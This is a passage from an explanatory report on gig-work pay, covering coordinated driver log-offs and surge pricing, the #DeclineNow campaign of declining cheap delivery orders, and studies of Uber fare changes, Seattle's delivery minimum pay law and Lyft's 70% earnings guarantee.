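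The statistical fit treats these minute-to-minute changes as a mixture of three kinds: no change, small changes caused by traffic and rounding, and jumps in the surge fee. The small changes follow a narrow bell curve centred on zero, and the jumps follow a wider one. The fit chooses the widths and shares of the two curves that make the recorded prices most likely. In a sample of locations, a typical small change was about 0.003, or 5 cents on a $16 fare, and a typical jump was about 0.05, or 80 cents.

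Each route then has two scores: the width of the surge curve, which measures how strong the surges are, and the curve's share, which measures how much they contribute. In Brussels and Johannesburg, the two curves were almost the same, so there was no real surge activity. San Francisco's airport had strong but infrequent surges. Routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and New York scored high on both, as Reagan National did, and the researchers consider log-offs a likely cause of the surges there.

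The fit can't confirm this because it uses only prices, and anything that makes fares jump frequently will produce the same two scores. For example, all 12 train stations had strong surges, and a train can release hundreds of passengers at once. The routes also ranged gradually from calm to volatile, so there was no natural line between places where drivers might be coordinating and places where they were not.

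Fares can also move in cycles without anyone intending it. Yu and colleagues cite a model by Freund and van Ryzin in which a platform that switches between just one high and one low price makes the supply of drivers rise and fall, without strategic behaviour. Drivers who each decide alone that a fare is too low will also log off at about the same time. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that confirming a coordinated shortage might require observing drivers directly.

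### Price cycles that drivers can't escape

Yu and colleagues modelled a whole area, such as a city centre when the bars close, where drivers and riders keep arriving. In their model, the platform can change the fare only gradually and doesn't take account of drivers who are waiting offline. The drivers all log off when the fare falls below one level and return when it rises above another, so the fare cycles, climbing while they are offline and falling while they are online.

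One of their examples can be restated in dollars and minutes. Suppose one driver arrives every five minutes and one rider every minute. Riders are willing to pay anything from nothing to $50, and a driver's time is worth $18 an hour. Fares exclude a separate payment that covers the cost of the trip itself. If no one logs off, the best steady fare is $40, which a fifth of riders accept, just enough to keep every driver busy.

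In the cycle, the fare rises from $15 to $45 over 30 minutes while all the drivers are offline. It falls back to $15 over the next 30 minutes, and the drivers log off again. Eight drivers are waiting when the fare starts to rise and 14 when it peaks.

The researchers call a cycle stable if the number of drivers who leave with riders in each round equals the number who arrive, so that the cycle repeats, and if the rule is a Nash equilibrium.

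A driver who logs on early, while the others are away, would face less competition for riders, but most of her pick-ups would be far away because the riders are scattered across the area. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* describes the same problem without any log-offs. When few drivers are idle, they spend their time on long pick-ups, which the study calls "wild goose chases", and earn little.

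Nor does she gain by logging off early, while the fare is falling, to wait for the next peak. At $45 only one rider in ten accepts, which means about one trip every ten minutes for 14 drivers. Yu and colleagues proved that the rule is an equilibrium if two things hold while drivers are online:

- The pay from an immediate trip, after the cost of the pick-up, never rises faster than the cost of waiting.
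- The pay from a trip at the lowest fare, plus the cost of waiting out the next offline period, is more than a driver could expect if the market froze at any moment of the online period.

In the example, the pay from an immediate trip falls throughout the online period, which satisfies the first condition. For the second, the $14.31 value of the last trip plus the $9 cost of the offline wait is $23.31, which is more than $20.49, the most she could expect from a frozen market.

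### Why drivers lose and riders may gain

Although no driver can do better alone, the drivers as a group do much worse than at the steady fare.

| Average per trip | Steady fare | Price cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | $40.00 | $26.25 |
| Driver's wait for a request | 3 min 45 sec | about 59 min |
| Pick-up time | 7 min 30 sec | about 2 min |
| Driver's pay after the cost of waiting and pick-up | $36.63 | $8.05 |
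| Rider's gain (most she would pay minus the fare) | $5.00 | $11.88 |

Twelve drivers arrive in an hour, and each needs a rider. At the steady fare, they have the full hour to find one. In the cycle, they are online for only half the hour, so riders must book twice as fast, which riders will do only if fares are lower. About 94% of the trips in this cycle pay less than $40, and few drivers ever receive the $45 peak they talk about.

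Yu and colleagues proved that drivers as a group lose in any stable cycle if the market is dense enough. When fares rise and fall at the same speed, the result mainly requires that demand would not double if pick-ups cost riders and drivers nothing. This is likely to hold in a busy area where a pick-up takes a few minutes. The proof also assumes a condition on riders' willingness to pay that many common patterns satisfy.

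Riders gain in the example because the same number of them travel at lower fares. But for half of each hour no one can get a ride, even someone who would pay $50. The model assumes that riders who find no car leave, and it ignores the burden of waiting for drivers to come back. The researchers expect that counting people who wait would reduce riders' gains. Even without counting that burden, the combined gain to drivers and riders falls by about half.

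### How a price floor ends the cycle

A platform can stop these cycles by setting a minimum fare. In the example, the 12 drivers who arrive in an hour can all leave within 30 minutes only if, on average, at least 40% of riders accept the fare, and 40% accept at $30. If the minimum is above $30 but below the steady fare of $40, fewer than 12 drivers leave in each round, so the rest pile up and the cycle can't repeat.

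When fares rise and fall equally fast, the researchers' rule of thumb sets the floor at the price where demand would be double its steady level. If fares can rise twice as fast as they fall, drivers spend less time offline and the remaining trips are easier to fit in. Demand then needs to reach only one and a half times its steady level, so the floor must be higher, at $35.

To set the floor, the platform must know how riders respond to price, and the right level changes with demand. The proof also covers only cycles in which drivers follow the simple two-threshold rule. Drivers might coordinate in a more complicated way, though that would take more organisation than watching the fare on a screen.

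Yu and colleagues considered two other remedies and rejected both. Raising fares more slowly makes waiting offline less attractive, but for a driver who earns $20 an hour, the increase would have to stay below about 33 cents a minute, which is too slow to respond to a real shortage. Letting drivers turn down distant requests would make it worthwhile to log on while others are offline, but it would also bring back the refusals that leave riders without a car.

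### Why the two models disagree

Schröder and colleagues found that a well-organised group can earn a fifth more by logging off, while Yu and colleagues found that drivers lose most of their net pay in some cycles. Much of the difference comes from where the drivers start.

The simulated airport lot has a large surplus of drivers, who wait 50 minutes between trips and earn the minimum fare of $16. They lose little by going offline because most would have been idle anyway, and since the fare is already at its minimum, log-offs can only raise it. In the city-centre example, drivers start with a $40 fare and a wait of under four minutes. They have almost no idle time, so going offline means giving up paid trips, and when they all return together the platform cuts the fare far below $40 to clear the surplus.

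Losing riders also has different effects in the two models. At the airport, a fixed group of 160 drivers can serve 35 fewer riders an hour and still earn more, because each remaining trip pays so much better. In the city centre, new drivers keep arriving and each must eventually leave with a rider, so drivers can't hold out for fewer, better-paid trips. A price floor is also limited in what it can do, because drivers in the airport simulation still gain from logging off even though the $16 base fare already acts as a floor.

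Reagan National in 2019 looks more like the lot. Drivers waited there for hours, close to the terminal, so a driver who stayed online alone would not have faced long pick-ups. That makes a gain for the group more plausible, but also makes cheating more tempting. Neither research team had records of what the drivers earned. Both models also leave out drivers elsewhere in the city who see the surge and head for the airport. If enough of them came, the lot would fill up and waits would grow, which could cancel out the extra $2.39 an hour.

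## Can workers raise pay by declining cheap orders together?

Drivers who log off together hope to raise every fare in the area. Couriers can instead stay online and decline the same low-paying order one after another, hoping to raise the pay for that order alone. The best-known attempt at this is #DeclineNow, a campaign among DoorDash couriers.

### The seven-dollar rule

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two gig workers in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, noticed that when one courier declined a delivery, DoorDash offered it to another for slightly more. They reasoned that couriers could set their own minimum price if enough of them refused cheap orders. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group that urged members to reject any delivery paying less than $7. By April 2021 it had about 40,000 members, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021).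 At the time, DoorDash's lowest offers paid $3, and Levy was declining about 99% of the offers he saw.

Couriers on forums often report that each refusal adds 25 cents to an order's pay. If so, a courier who declines a $4 order gets nothing, and the next courier sees it at $4.25. The first courier gains only if others refuse orders that later reach her. A courier who accepts everything can still collect the increases and so free ride, benefiting from the joint effort without contributing to it.

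The group's moderators tried to enforce the $7 minimum by suspending members who questioned it, and one former moderator said she had suspended hundreds. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, told Bloomberg News that people rarely stick to such actions unless they face consequences for abandoning them. But the group could punish only its own members, and Dubal pointed out that DoorDash kept attracting new couriers with bonuses.

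Some couriers objected to the $7 minimum. Amy Lee, a courier who runs a blog on gig work, argued that costs and order volumes differ too much between places for one minimum to suit everyone. In Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*, a member of the group said $7 was a floor, and that a $7 order might be acceptable for two miles but not for ten.

Couriers also couldn't always tell which orders met the rule, because the minimum on the offer screen could leave out part of a large tip. An order shown at $13 might pay $20. According to KQED, DoorDash said many drivers would keep declining deliveries if it always showed the full amount. Some #DeclineNow members ran an old version of the app on a cheap Android phone to see the full amount before accepting.

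### What happens to a refused order

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the campaign. One order arrives every minute, and the software offers it to a random idle courier. Couriers who take part refuse it until the pay reaches a threshold, while the others accept any offer. After each refusal, the pay rises by a fixed step and the software again picks at random from the idle couriers, including the one who just refused. A courier who accepts is busy for 30 minutes.

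The researchers used a starting pay of $4, the campaign's $7 threshold and a step of $0.25. The number of refusals an order needs is therefore

*Z* = (threshold − starting pay) / step = (7 − 4) / 0.25 = 12

A participant ends up with the order only if the software picks participants 13 times in a row, 12 to refuse it and one to accept it at $7. If *q* is the share of participants among the idle couriers, then

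chance that a participant gets the order = *q*^(*Z*+1) = *q*^13

If the software picks a non-participant at any point, that courier takes the order at whatever it then pays.

| Participants among idle couriers | Chance that a participant gets the order | Average pay when a non-participant gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 8,000 | $4.25 |
| 70% | about 1 in 100 | $4.55 |
| 90% | about 1 in 4 | $5.14 |
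| 95% | about 1 in 2 | $5.32 |

Participants are about 2,000 times more likely to succeed when they make up nine in ten of the idle couriers than when they make up half. They usually make up a larger share of the idle couriers than of the whole workforce, because the couriers who accept everything are out on deliveries while participants wait.

### When couriers are scarce

With 60 orders an hour, each taking 30 minutes, 30 couriers are just enough to deliver them. If there are 30 or fewer, a courier gets a new order as soon as she is free, and nobody else is waiting for it. If she refuses, the software can only offer it to her again for 25 cents more, until the offer reaches $7.

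Sigg and colleagues put driving costs at 60 cents a mile for six miles, or $3.60 an order. Each courier completes two orders an hour:

- a participant earns 2 × ($7 − $3.60) = $6.80 an hour
- a courier who accepts everything earns 2 × ($4 − $3.60) = $0.80 an hour

The $6 gap is the number of orders each courier completes in an hour multiplied by the difference between the threshold and the starting pay. The researchers proved that when couriers are scarce, participants always gain this amount and free riders gain nothing, because free riders never receive orders that others have declined.

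These results depend on the software returning a refused order to the same courier 12 times, and on the refusals taking no time. Twelve refusals would take two minutes at 10 seconds each, or ten minutes if the courier let DoorDash's 50-second countdown run out each time.

### When there are too many couriers

Now suppose 60 couriers are online, twice as many as needed to deliver the orders. If nobody declines an order, each courier completes one an hour and keeps $0.40 after driving costs. The table shows the model's approximate results for campaigns of three sizes.

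| Couriers who take part | Hourly earnings of a participant | Hourly earnings of a free rider |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 60 | $0 | $0.50 |
| 30 of 60 | $1.00 | $2.40 |
| 54 of 60 | $3.10 | $3.30 |

When six of the 60 couriers take part, they wait all day while the other 54 take every order, so they lose the 40 cents they would have made. When half take part, participants complete about one order in seven. Everyone earns more than before, but a free rider, who doesn't take part, makes more than twice as much as a participant. When 54 take part, the six free riders can complete at most 12 orders an hour, which leaves at least 48 for the participants, and the two groups earn about the same.

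Sigg and colleagues proved that the average courier gains from the campaign whatever its size and however many couriers are online, because refusals in their model can only raise pay and never cause an order to be lost. They also proved that taking part is better than free riding, even with oversupply, if the campaign is large enough and the oversupply small enough. Participants do well when there are too few free riders to handle all the orders, because pay for some orders must then rise to $7.

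These results depend heavily on driving costs. The 60 cents a mile comes from the US tax authority's standard rate, which covers wear on the car as well as fuel. A courier with a cheap, efficient car might spend 30 cents. At that cost, the 60 couriers would each earn $2.20 an hour without a campaign. If half of them took part, the participants would earn only about $1.50, less than without a campaign, while free riders would earn about $5.50. Lee's complaint about differing costs therefore applies to whether participants gain from a campaign, as well as to where to set the minimum.

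In practice the software considers only couriers near the restaurant. The researchers tested the effect of this limit by letting the software choose among only ten random idle couriers for each order. Participants did slightly better than before and free riders slightly worse, because a group of ten sometimes contains hardly any free riders.

### Working in shifts

Sigg and colleagues suggest that participants take turns, because the campaign works best when few couriers are online. If 54 of the 60 couriers split into three shifts, 18 are online at a time, along with the six free riders. Only 24 couriers are then available for work that needs 30, and each participant earns $6.80 an hour instead of about $3.10.

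The couriers gain, but customers are worse off because 24 couriers can deliver only 48 of the 60 orders that arrive each hour, leaving 12 undelivered.

Shifts also mean fewer people refusing orders at any moment. If 100 couriers are available and half take part, participants get about one order in 85 when they all work at once. If they split into two shifts, 25 participants work alongside 50 free riders, who can easily do all the work, and participants get about one order in 2,000. In simulations with 50, 100 and 150 couriers, adding shifts raised participants' earnings only once the campaign passed a certain size, which grew with the number of couriers.

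The simulations assume that orders arrive at the same rate at every hour. Customers order mostly at mealtimes, so somebody would have to work the quiet shift, and the group would need a way to share the dinner rush fairly. Sigg and colleagues acknowledge that shifts take more coordination than declining, which each courier can do alone. Software might help workers coordinate. *A Bottom-Up End-User Intelligent Assistant Approach to Empower Gig Workers* (2022) proposed linking workers' personal software assistants, which could advise everyone in a labour action to decline tasks of a certain kind. But couriers outside the group could still log on and take the work.

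### How platforms price refused orders

The 25-cent step comes from couriers' reports. DoorDash's *How Dasher Pay Works* lists base pay of $2 to more than $10, with higher pay for offers less popular with couriers, but gives no amount per refusal. The amount matters because, with nine in ten idle couriers taking part, participants would get about one order in two if each refusal added 50 cents, but only one in 26 if it added 10 cents.

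DoorDash can also lower the starting offer. If orders began at $2 instead of $4, participants would need 20 refusals to reach $7 and would get about one order in nine instead of one in four. Diamond (2024) reported that a New Jersey courier received $1 in base pay for each delivery on one trip, half what he had been getting two months earlier.

Refused orders seem to rise in price on other platforms. James Farrar, a gig worker activist, wrote in 2023 that Deliveroo had raised one offer from £6.04 to £9.20 after 90 minutes of refusals. The food would have been very late by then.

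Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Framework for Multi-stage Bonus Allocation in meal delivery Platform* that the Chinese delivery company Meituan shows each order to several nearby couriers at once and raises the pay as time passes. A simple version adds 3 yuan after ten minutes and 6 yuan after twenty. Orders that nobody has taken after 50 minutes are cancelled. At the time, about 165,000 of Meituan's 30 million daily orders ended without a courier.

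Wu and colleagues describe a newer method that predicts how much a bonus would raise each order's chance of being accepted, then directs the money where it makes the most difference. In one example, 2 yuan raised the chance by 1 percentage point for an order that couriers already liked and by 38 points for an unpopular one. Couriers who refused one kind of order together might therefore attract bonuses to it at first. But Meituan fixes the total budget in advance and cuts bonuses when spending runs more than 10% over plan, so a large campaign would mostly spread the same money over more orders.

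When 30 of the 60 couriers join in declining cheap orders, the average payment on Sigg and colleagues' platform rises from $4 to about $5.30 an order. The platform keeps paying because it has no spending limit.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether couriers wait for a bonus by offering up to 3.5 yuan extra on orders still unclaimed after ten minutes. Couriers accepted about as many orders in the first ten minutes as they did without the bonus. The couriers were not organised, so the test shows only that they don't wait individually for small bonuses.

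DoorDash's pricing is more flexible than a fixed step. Feng, Liao and Xie (2026), in *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization*, describe software that sets peak pay, a bonus for busy times and places, together with the share of orders that couriers carry in combined trips. It chooses both to make deliveries as fast as possible within a total budget. The engineers plan to extend this approach to base pay. One of their main measures of supply is utilisation, which falls when couriers stay online but refuse orders. A campaign could therefore make an area look well supplied and reduce its peak pay.

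### Customers, penalties and the law

In the model, an order arrives every minute, however slow or expensive deliveries become. DoorDash expects slower deliveries to reduce future orders, and its engineers use delivery time as a stand-in for how much customers will order. At Meituan, orders that nobody accepted caused more than 55% of roughly 30,000 bad reviews a day.

A modest drop in orders would undo the campaign's best case, in which 30 couriers receive 60 orders an hour, everyone is busy, and participants earn $6 an hour more than the others. If orders fell to 48 an hour, 24 couriers could handle them, and all 30 would be competing for work.

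The model also has no penalty for refusing orders. Its software picks couriers at random, regardless of what they have refused, whereas DoorDash has offered couriers who accept more orders priority for well-paid ones. If free riders saw the better orders first, participants would have fewer chances to benefit from the pay increases they had created.

Another simplification, starting every order at $4, may understate the benefit of taking part. A participant who refuses an order in the model can only wait for the pay on another to rise. Real offers vary, so she can also gain by holding out for better ones, which may be why Levy could turn down almost everything and stay busy.

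Organised refusals also carry a legal risk in the United States. DoorDash couriers are independent contractors, and *Designing Individualized Policy and Technology Interventions to Improve Gig Work Conditions* (2023) explains that courts can treat joint action by contractors as an illegal cartel under federal antitrust law. Levy and Kanelopoulos maintain that the campaign doesn't break DoorDash's terms of service.

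### Has the campaign raised pay?

Members of #DeclineNow told Bloomberg News that they had raised pay across the country, but the reporters found no reliable way to measure the effect. DoorDash said only that couriers were free to refuse and that coordinated refusals slowed deliveries.

The most quoted figures come from a test that couriers in a Facebook group ran and Lee published on her blog. Some couriers accepted every order and others declined the low-paying ones.

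| | Accepted everything | Declined low-paying orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay per hour | $12.41 | $21.15 |
| Gross pay per mile | $0.68 | $1.26 |

Each group's figures covered a little over nine hours of work. Sigg and colleagues cite the test as evidence that the strategy works, but it compares choosy couriers with couriers who took everything, so the gap could come entirely from picking better orders. Measuring the campaign's effect would require comparing pay for the same kinds of order in places with many participants and places with few. The published figures also come with no explanation of how the couriers were divided into groups, and more experienced couriers may have been the choosier ones.

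Comparing pay before and after the campaign's launch wouldn't settle the question either, because DoorDash was changing its pay system at the same time. Under the old system, DoorDash paid as little as $1 of its own money and used customers' tips to reach a guaranteed minimum. After the change, it raised pay on some of its lowest-paying jobs, and the share of deliveries paying under $3 fell from 5% in August 2019 to 4% by the end of October, according to Fortune (2019). The campaign also began in October.

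No study appears to have measured the campaign's effect since, and no public dataset seems to track how an order's pay changes after each refusal. Two later papers, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) and *Sync or Sink* (2025), model groups that try to steer software that learns from data, but neither tests the order-declining model.

The closest large-scale evidence is about individual choices. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of nearly 2 million grocery deliveries, which found that couriers accepted better-paid tasks sooner, but that each extra dollar sped up acceptance less than the one before. Route length, time of day and whether the courier had to deal with the customer mattered about as much as pay, and a single minimum dollar amount for accepting orders doesn't account for them.

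## Why can a rise in pay per task leave hourly earnings unchanged?

Couriers who decline low-paying orders are trying to raise pay per task, which a platform can also do by changing its rates and a city can do by law. But hourly earnings also depend on how many tasks each worker completes in an hour, and that number tends to fall when pay per task rises.

Suppose 30 couriers deliver 60 orders an hour. Each completes two at $8 and earns $16 an hour. If pay rises by 10% to $8.80 and nothing else changes, each earns $17.60. But people who wouldn't deliver for $16 an hour may do it for $17.60, and couriers already on the road may stay out longer. Every extra courier leaves fewer orders for the rest. In a market with free entry, new workers can join until expected earnings fall to what they could earn elsewhere. If that is $16 an hour, couriers keep joining until

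tasks per hour = $16 ÷ $8.80 = 1.82

Workers then complete about 9% fewer tasks per hour (1 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.909). The average wait between tasks grows from 10 minutes to 13, and utilisation falls from 67% to 61%.

Customers can cause the same result without a single new courier, if the platform passes the cost on to them and they order less.

| After pay rises to $8.80 | Couriers | Orders per hour | Tasks per courier per hour | Hourly earnings |
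|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 30 | 60 | 2.00 | $17.60 |
| Couriers join | 33 | 60 | 1.82 | $16.00 |
| Customers order less | 30 | 54.5 | 1.82 | $16.00 |
| Some of both | 31.5 | 57.3 | 1.82 | $16.00 |

### When the gain survives

An and colleagues worked out the general case with a model in which people choose between delivery and other uses of their time, and the platform shares orders evenly among the couriers online. Their result simplifies to

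percentage change in hourly earnings ÷ percentage change in pay per task = (1 + *D*) / (1 + *S*)

*D* is the percentage change in orders when pay per task rises by 1%, so it is normally negative. *S* is the labour supply elasticity of all couriers together, meaning the percentage change in their total hours when hourly earnings rise by 1%. With free entry, *S* is infinite. The table gives the approximate change in hourly earnings after a 10% rise in pay per task.

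| Change in orders for each 1% rise in pay | *S* = 0 (nobody joins) | *S* = 1 | *S* = 4 | Free entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10% | +5% | +2% | 0 |
| −0.5% | +5% | +2.5% | +1% | 0 |
| −1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5% | −5% | −2.5% | −1% | 0 |

Workers therefore keep some of the gain only if something limits entry and customers cut their orders by a smaller percentage than pay rises. *D* also depends on who pays for the rise. If the platform funds it from its own share, customers pay the same price and *D* is close to zero.

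The elasticities of 1.2 to 1.8 from the Boston experiment can't substitute for *S* because they describe only people who already drove for Uber, and *S* must also reflect people who would start driving.

An and colleagues conclude that cities cannot raise gig workers' earnings for long without some barrier to entry, and that such barriers take away the flexibility that attracts many people to the work.

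### Uber's fare changes in 36 cities

Uber repeatedly changed its standard fares between 2014 and 2017, which changed pay per trip because drivers received a share of the fare. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, followed 36 US cities for 138 weeks. For each city and week, they calculated the price of the same 6-mile, 16-minute trip without surge. They compared cities where that price changed with cities where it didn't, allowing each city its own long-run trend. Most of the changes were cuts, the largest in January 2015 and January 2016, but increases and cuts had similar effects in opposite directions.

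Drivers' hourly earnings rose by about 6% in the first week after a 10% fare increase. By the eighth week, the gain had shrunk to about 1%. Over the whole period, the researchers estimated these average effects:

| Measure | Effect of a 10% higher fare |
|---|---|
| Average surge multiplier | −2% |
| Time spent carrying passengers, all drivers combined | −2.5% |
| Utilisation | −7% |
| Riders' waiting time | −6% |
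| Drivers' hourly earnings | +0.7%, not distinguishable from zero |

The figures fit the earnings identity. With the fare up 10%, the surge multiplier down 2% and utilisation down 7%, hourly earnings are multiplied by 1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93, or almost exactly 1.

Utilisation fell by 7% while time with passengers fell by only 2.5%, so drivers must have spent nearly 5% more hours online. About two thirds of the fall in utilisation therefore came from these extra hours and a third from lost trips. More drivers were active, but most of the extra hours came from each active driver working longer. Hourly earnings can return to their old level without many new workers if existing workers add enough hours.

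Drivers kept working the extra hours even after their hourly earnings returned to normal, and Hall and colleagues infer that they were still slightly better off. An hour with fewer passengers takes less fuel and effort and puts less wear on the car, and drivers without a passenger go about 30% slower. When the researchers subtracted 30 cents for each mile, the estimated gain was still slightly positive but very imprecise. Riders got cars sooner because more free drivers were nearby, but they travelled less, and the researchers conclude that riders were probably worse off.

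Two of the three researchers worked for Uber and owned its shares, though their contract kept the company from reviewing the manuscript. A more direct concern is that Uber chose where to change fares and made the biggest January cuts in cities where drivers were least busy. Hall and colleagues found no sign that earnings or utilisation were already changing before fares did, and the results barely changed when they controlled for local unemployment or Uber's market share. Uber had little or no direct competition in many of these cities at the time, so drivers could not switch to another app as easily as they can now.

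The pattern also occurs outside apps. Hall and colleagues cite research by Hsieh and Moretti on US estate agents, who earn a fixed percentage of the sale price. Agents in cities where house prices rose did not earn more over ten years, because more people became agents and each sold fewer homes.

### Seattle's minimum pay for deliveries

A Seattle law raised delivery pay on 13 January 2024 by requiring apps to pay at least 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, with a minimum of $5 an offer. Paid time runs from when the courier accepts an offer to when she completes it, so time between offers is unpaid. Tips don't count toward the minimum. A 20-minute, 4-mile delivery therefore pays at least $11.76.

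An and colleagues studied the law with data from Gridwise, an app that gig workers use to track their earnings across platforms. The records cover 2.8 million deliveries and rides by 5,930 people in Washington State from August 2023 to July 2024. Perhaps one driver in ten uses Gridwise, and people who do a lot of gig work are probably more likely to install it.

The main comparison is between 377 couriers who had worked mostly in Seattle before the law and 908 who had worked elsewhere in the state. All had made more than about 20 deliveries a month. The researchers left out couriers who worked only in the suburbs around Seattle, since they could easily have started working in the city when pay went up.

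Average base pay for a delivery in Seattle rose from $5.37 to $12.52. The Seattle couriers gained less than that on average, because they made about half their deliveries outside the city limits, where the law doesn't apply.

| Seattle couriers | Average before the law | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per task | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per task | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Bonuses and later adjustments per task | $0.33 | +$0.92 |
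| Total pay per task | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Tasks per month | 106 | −16 |
| Tasks per hour | 1.98 | −0.34 |
| Wait between tasks (Uber Eats and Grubhub) | 6.9 min | +5.4 min |
| Utilisation (Uber Eats and Grubhub) | 76% | −11 percentage points |
| Hours per month | 54 | −1, not distinguishable from zero |
| Monthly earnings | $1,072 | +$28, not distinguishable from zero |

A chart in NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers* (2026) shows couriers' monthly earnings about $175 higher in the first month, when pay per task had jumped but the number of tasks had not yet fallen. From the second month on, couriers who were still delivering completed about a quarter fewer tasks, and the gain disappeared.

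Couriers got little rest during the longer waits because they travelled about a quarter of a mile further between one drop-off and the next pickup, probably to get back to busy areas. There was also little sign that they made up for the lost deliveries by carrying passengers.

The estimate of no gain in monthly earnings is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of about $83 to a gain of about $139. An and colleagues also don't estimate hourly earnings directly. Multiplying average pay per task by average tasks per hour gives about $20.50 before the law and almost $23 after it, a rise of roughly 11%. This check is rough because the product of two averages isn't the average hourly wage, and it ignores the cost of the extra driving. Still, the data are too imprecise to rule out that couriers earned somewhat more per hour and worked slightly fewer hours.

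### Entry, fewer orders and lower tips

Lower tips offset more than a third of the rise in base pay. Tips fell most on Uber Eats and Instacart, which stopped letting Seattle customers tip at checkout. If tips per task had stayed the same, couriers would still have lost about $84 a month in tips because they made 16 fewer deliveries. But their total earnings would have risen by about $88 a month, or 8%, at least until the higher earnings drew in more couriers.

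An and colleagues suggest that the apps may have removed the tipping option partly to turn drivers against the law. If so, tips could recover once the companies accept the law as permanent.

Customers also ordered less after DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats each added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders, and the number of deliveries in the Gridwise records fell in Seattle compared with the rest of the state. Only couriers who had been active before the law lost deliveries. Within three months, newcomers were making most of Seattle's deliveries, while elsewhere in the state established couriers still made twice as many as newcomers.

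The researchers take this as a sign of nearly free entry. The evidence is suggestive because newcomers' deliveries in Seattle kept growing while the market shrank, but they grew only about as fast as newcomers' deliveries elsewhere. A newcomer in this data is also anyone with no recorded delivery before the law, which could include an experienced courier who had only just installed Gridwise.

We can't tell from unchanged earnings how much entry mattered, because the gain in the formula above is zero both when workers can enter freely and when orders fall by the same percentage as pay rises. An and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but think entry is the more likely explanation because newcomers' share was growing.

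Occasional couriers, who had made about six deliveries a month, may have done a little better. Their pay per task rose by about as much, and they did not complete fewer tasks. Their estimated monthly earnings rose by about $23 from a base of $63, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure they gained. When anyone can start delivering, much of the benefit of a pay law can go to people who deliver occasionally or who weren't delivering before.

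Lebowitz (2026), in *'Really Precarious'*, reports that a city review credited New York's separate pay law for delivery workers with raising wages. The review also found that working conditions were still poor and workers still risked losing their accounts.

### Lyft's 70% guarantee

Lyft's experience seems to contradict both studies. In February 2024, the company promised drivers in its major markets at least 70% of what their riders paid each week, after taxes and other outside fees. If a driver's share fell short, Lyft paid the difference. It also began showing drivers how it split each fare. Three months later, it extended both changes nationwide.

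Li and colleagues used the delay and records of about 47 million rides to compare drivers in Los Angeles, which got the changes first, with drivers in two neighbouring markets. A driver joined the scheme when she dropped off a rider in Los Angeles, and the guarantee then covered all her trips, wherever she drove. Because the drivers who joined differed from those who didn't, the researchers made four comparisons.

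| Comparison | Drivers | Weekly hours | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers based in or near Los Angeles, those who had joined against those who hadn't yet | 55,219 | +33% | +75% |
| Drivers just inside and just outside the Los Angeles boundary | 9,040 | +19% | +35% |
| The same drivers a year earlier | 5,055 | +22% | +67% |
| The same drivers a year earlier, only those who had worked entirely in Los Angeles and joined in the first week | 1,335 | +9% | +18% |

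The percentages are calculated from the published coefficients. Li and colleagues report 8.6% to 33.3% for hours and 18.1% to 80.6% for hourly earnings, but their largest earnings coefficient corresponds to 75%.

These effects are very large for a guarantee that often made no difference to pay. Some drivers had already received more than the guaranteed 70% in each of the previous weeks, so the guarantee could hardly have raised their pay. Their hours still rose by 31%, compared with 42% for the others. Li and colleagues conclude that seeing the split of each fare had an effect of its own. This result could also mean that the method overstates the effect for everyone.

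### Why Lyft's drivers appear to gain

The biggest difference is what counts as an hour. Hall and colleagues counted all the time a driver was online. Lyft's data did not record when drivers became available, so Li and colleagues counted only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the rider. Their measure leaves out the time spent waiting for the next request, which grows when more drivers come online. By this measure, the courier at the start of this section would earn $24 an hour before the rise in pay and $26.40 after it, even if new couriers had brought her earnings per hour online back to $16.

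The records also contain an entry for every driver in every week, and a week without trips counts as zero hourly earnings. A driver who works three weeks out of four instead of two therefore has higher average hourly earnings in the records, even if their pay per hour worked does not rise.

Joining the scheme required a trip in Los Angeles, so everyone who joined was working that week, while some drivers in the comparison group were not. This would make the guarantee look more effective than it was, especially in the first weeks, and the estimated effects were largest just after drivers joined. The researchers weighted the groups to make their earlier activity similar. They also applied the same grouping to the previous year's data and found no comparable effect, which makes it less likely that the two groups were already following different trends. This check doesn't correct for the fact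 that everyone who joined was working that week. The smallest of the four estimates, 8.6% more hours, is probably the safest, though it too includes only people who were driving in the launch week.

Comparing drivers can also hide the trips that one group takes from the other. Suppose 100 drivers share 200 trips an hour, and half of them join a scheme that leads them to work 20% more. The 200 trips are then spread over 110 hours of driving instead of 100. Drivers in the scheme complete about 109 trips and the others about 91, so the scheme appears to raise trips by 20%, although the total has not changed. Hall and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole cities. An and colleagues compared drivers but left out the suburbs, which made it less likely that one group was taking work from the other. The boundary comparison in Los Angeles, however, deliberately used drivers who worked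 close together.

Li and colleagues found evidence that riders responded. Riders in Los Angeles opened the app about 3% more often than those in the neighbouring markets, and ride requests rose most in the busiest areas, where waits became about 3% shorter. Extra demand can keep drivers busy, but 3% isn't enough by itself to match even an 8.6% rise in hours. A larger share of app openings also turned into rides, but the researchers couldn't publish the size of the increase because Lyft treats it as confidential. Drivers also helped keep themselves busy by shifting towards busy places and rush hours.

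Some of the difference may be real. Uber's fare increases and Seattle's law made customers pay more, whereas Lyft's guarantee came with no fare increase, so *D* in the formula was zero or even positive. Lyft also acted alone, so its gain in hours could have come partly from Uber, and the preliminary results suggest that drivers who used several apps responded more strongly. Hours that move between apps don't add to the number of cars competing for riders in the city. Seattle's law applied to all the large delivery apps at once, which gave couriers less reason to switch between them.

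### New York's pay formula

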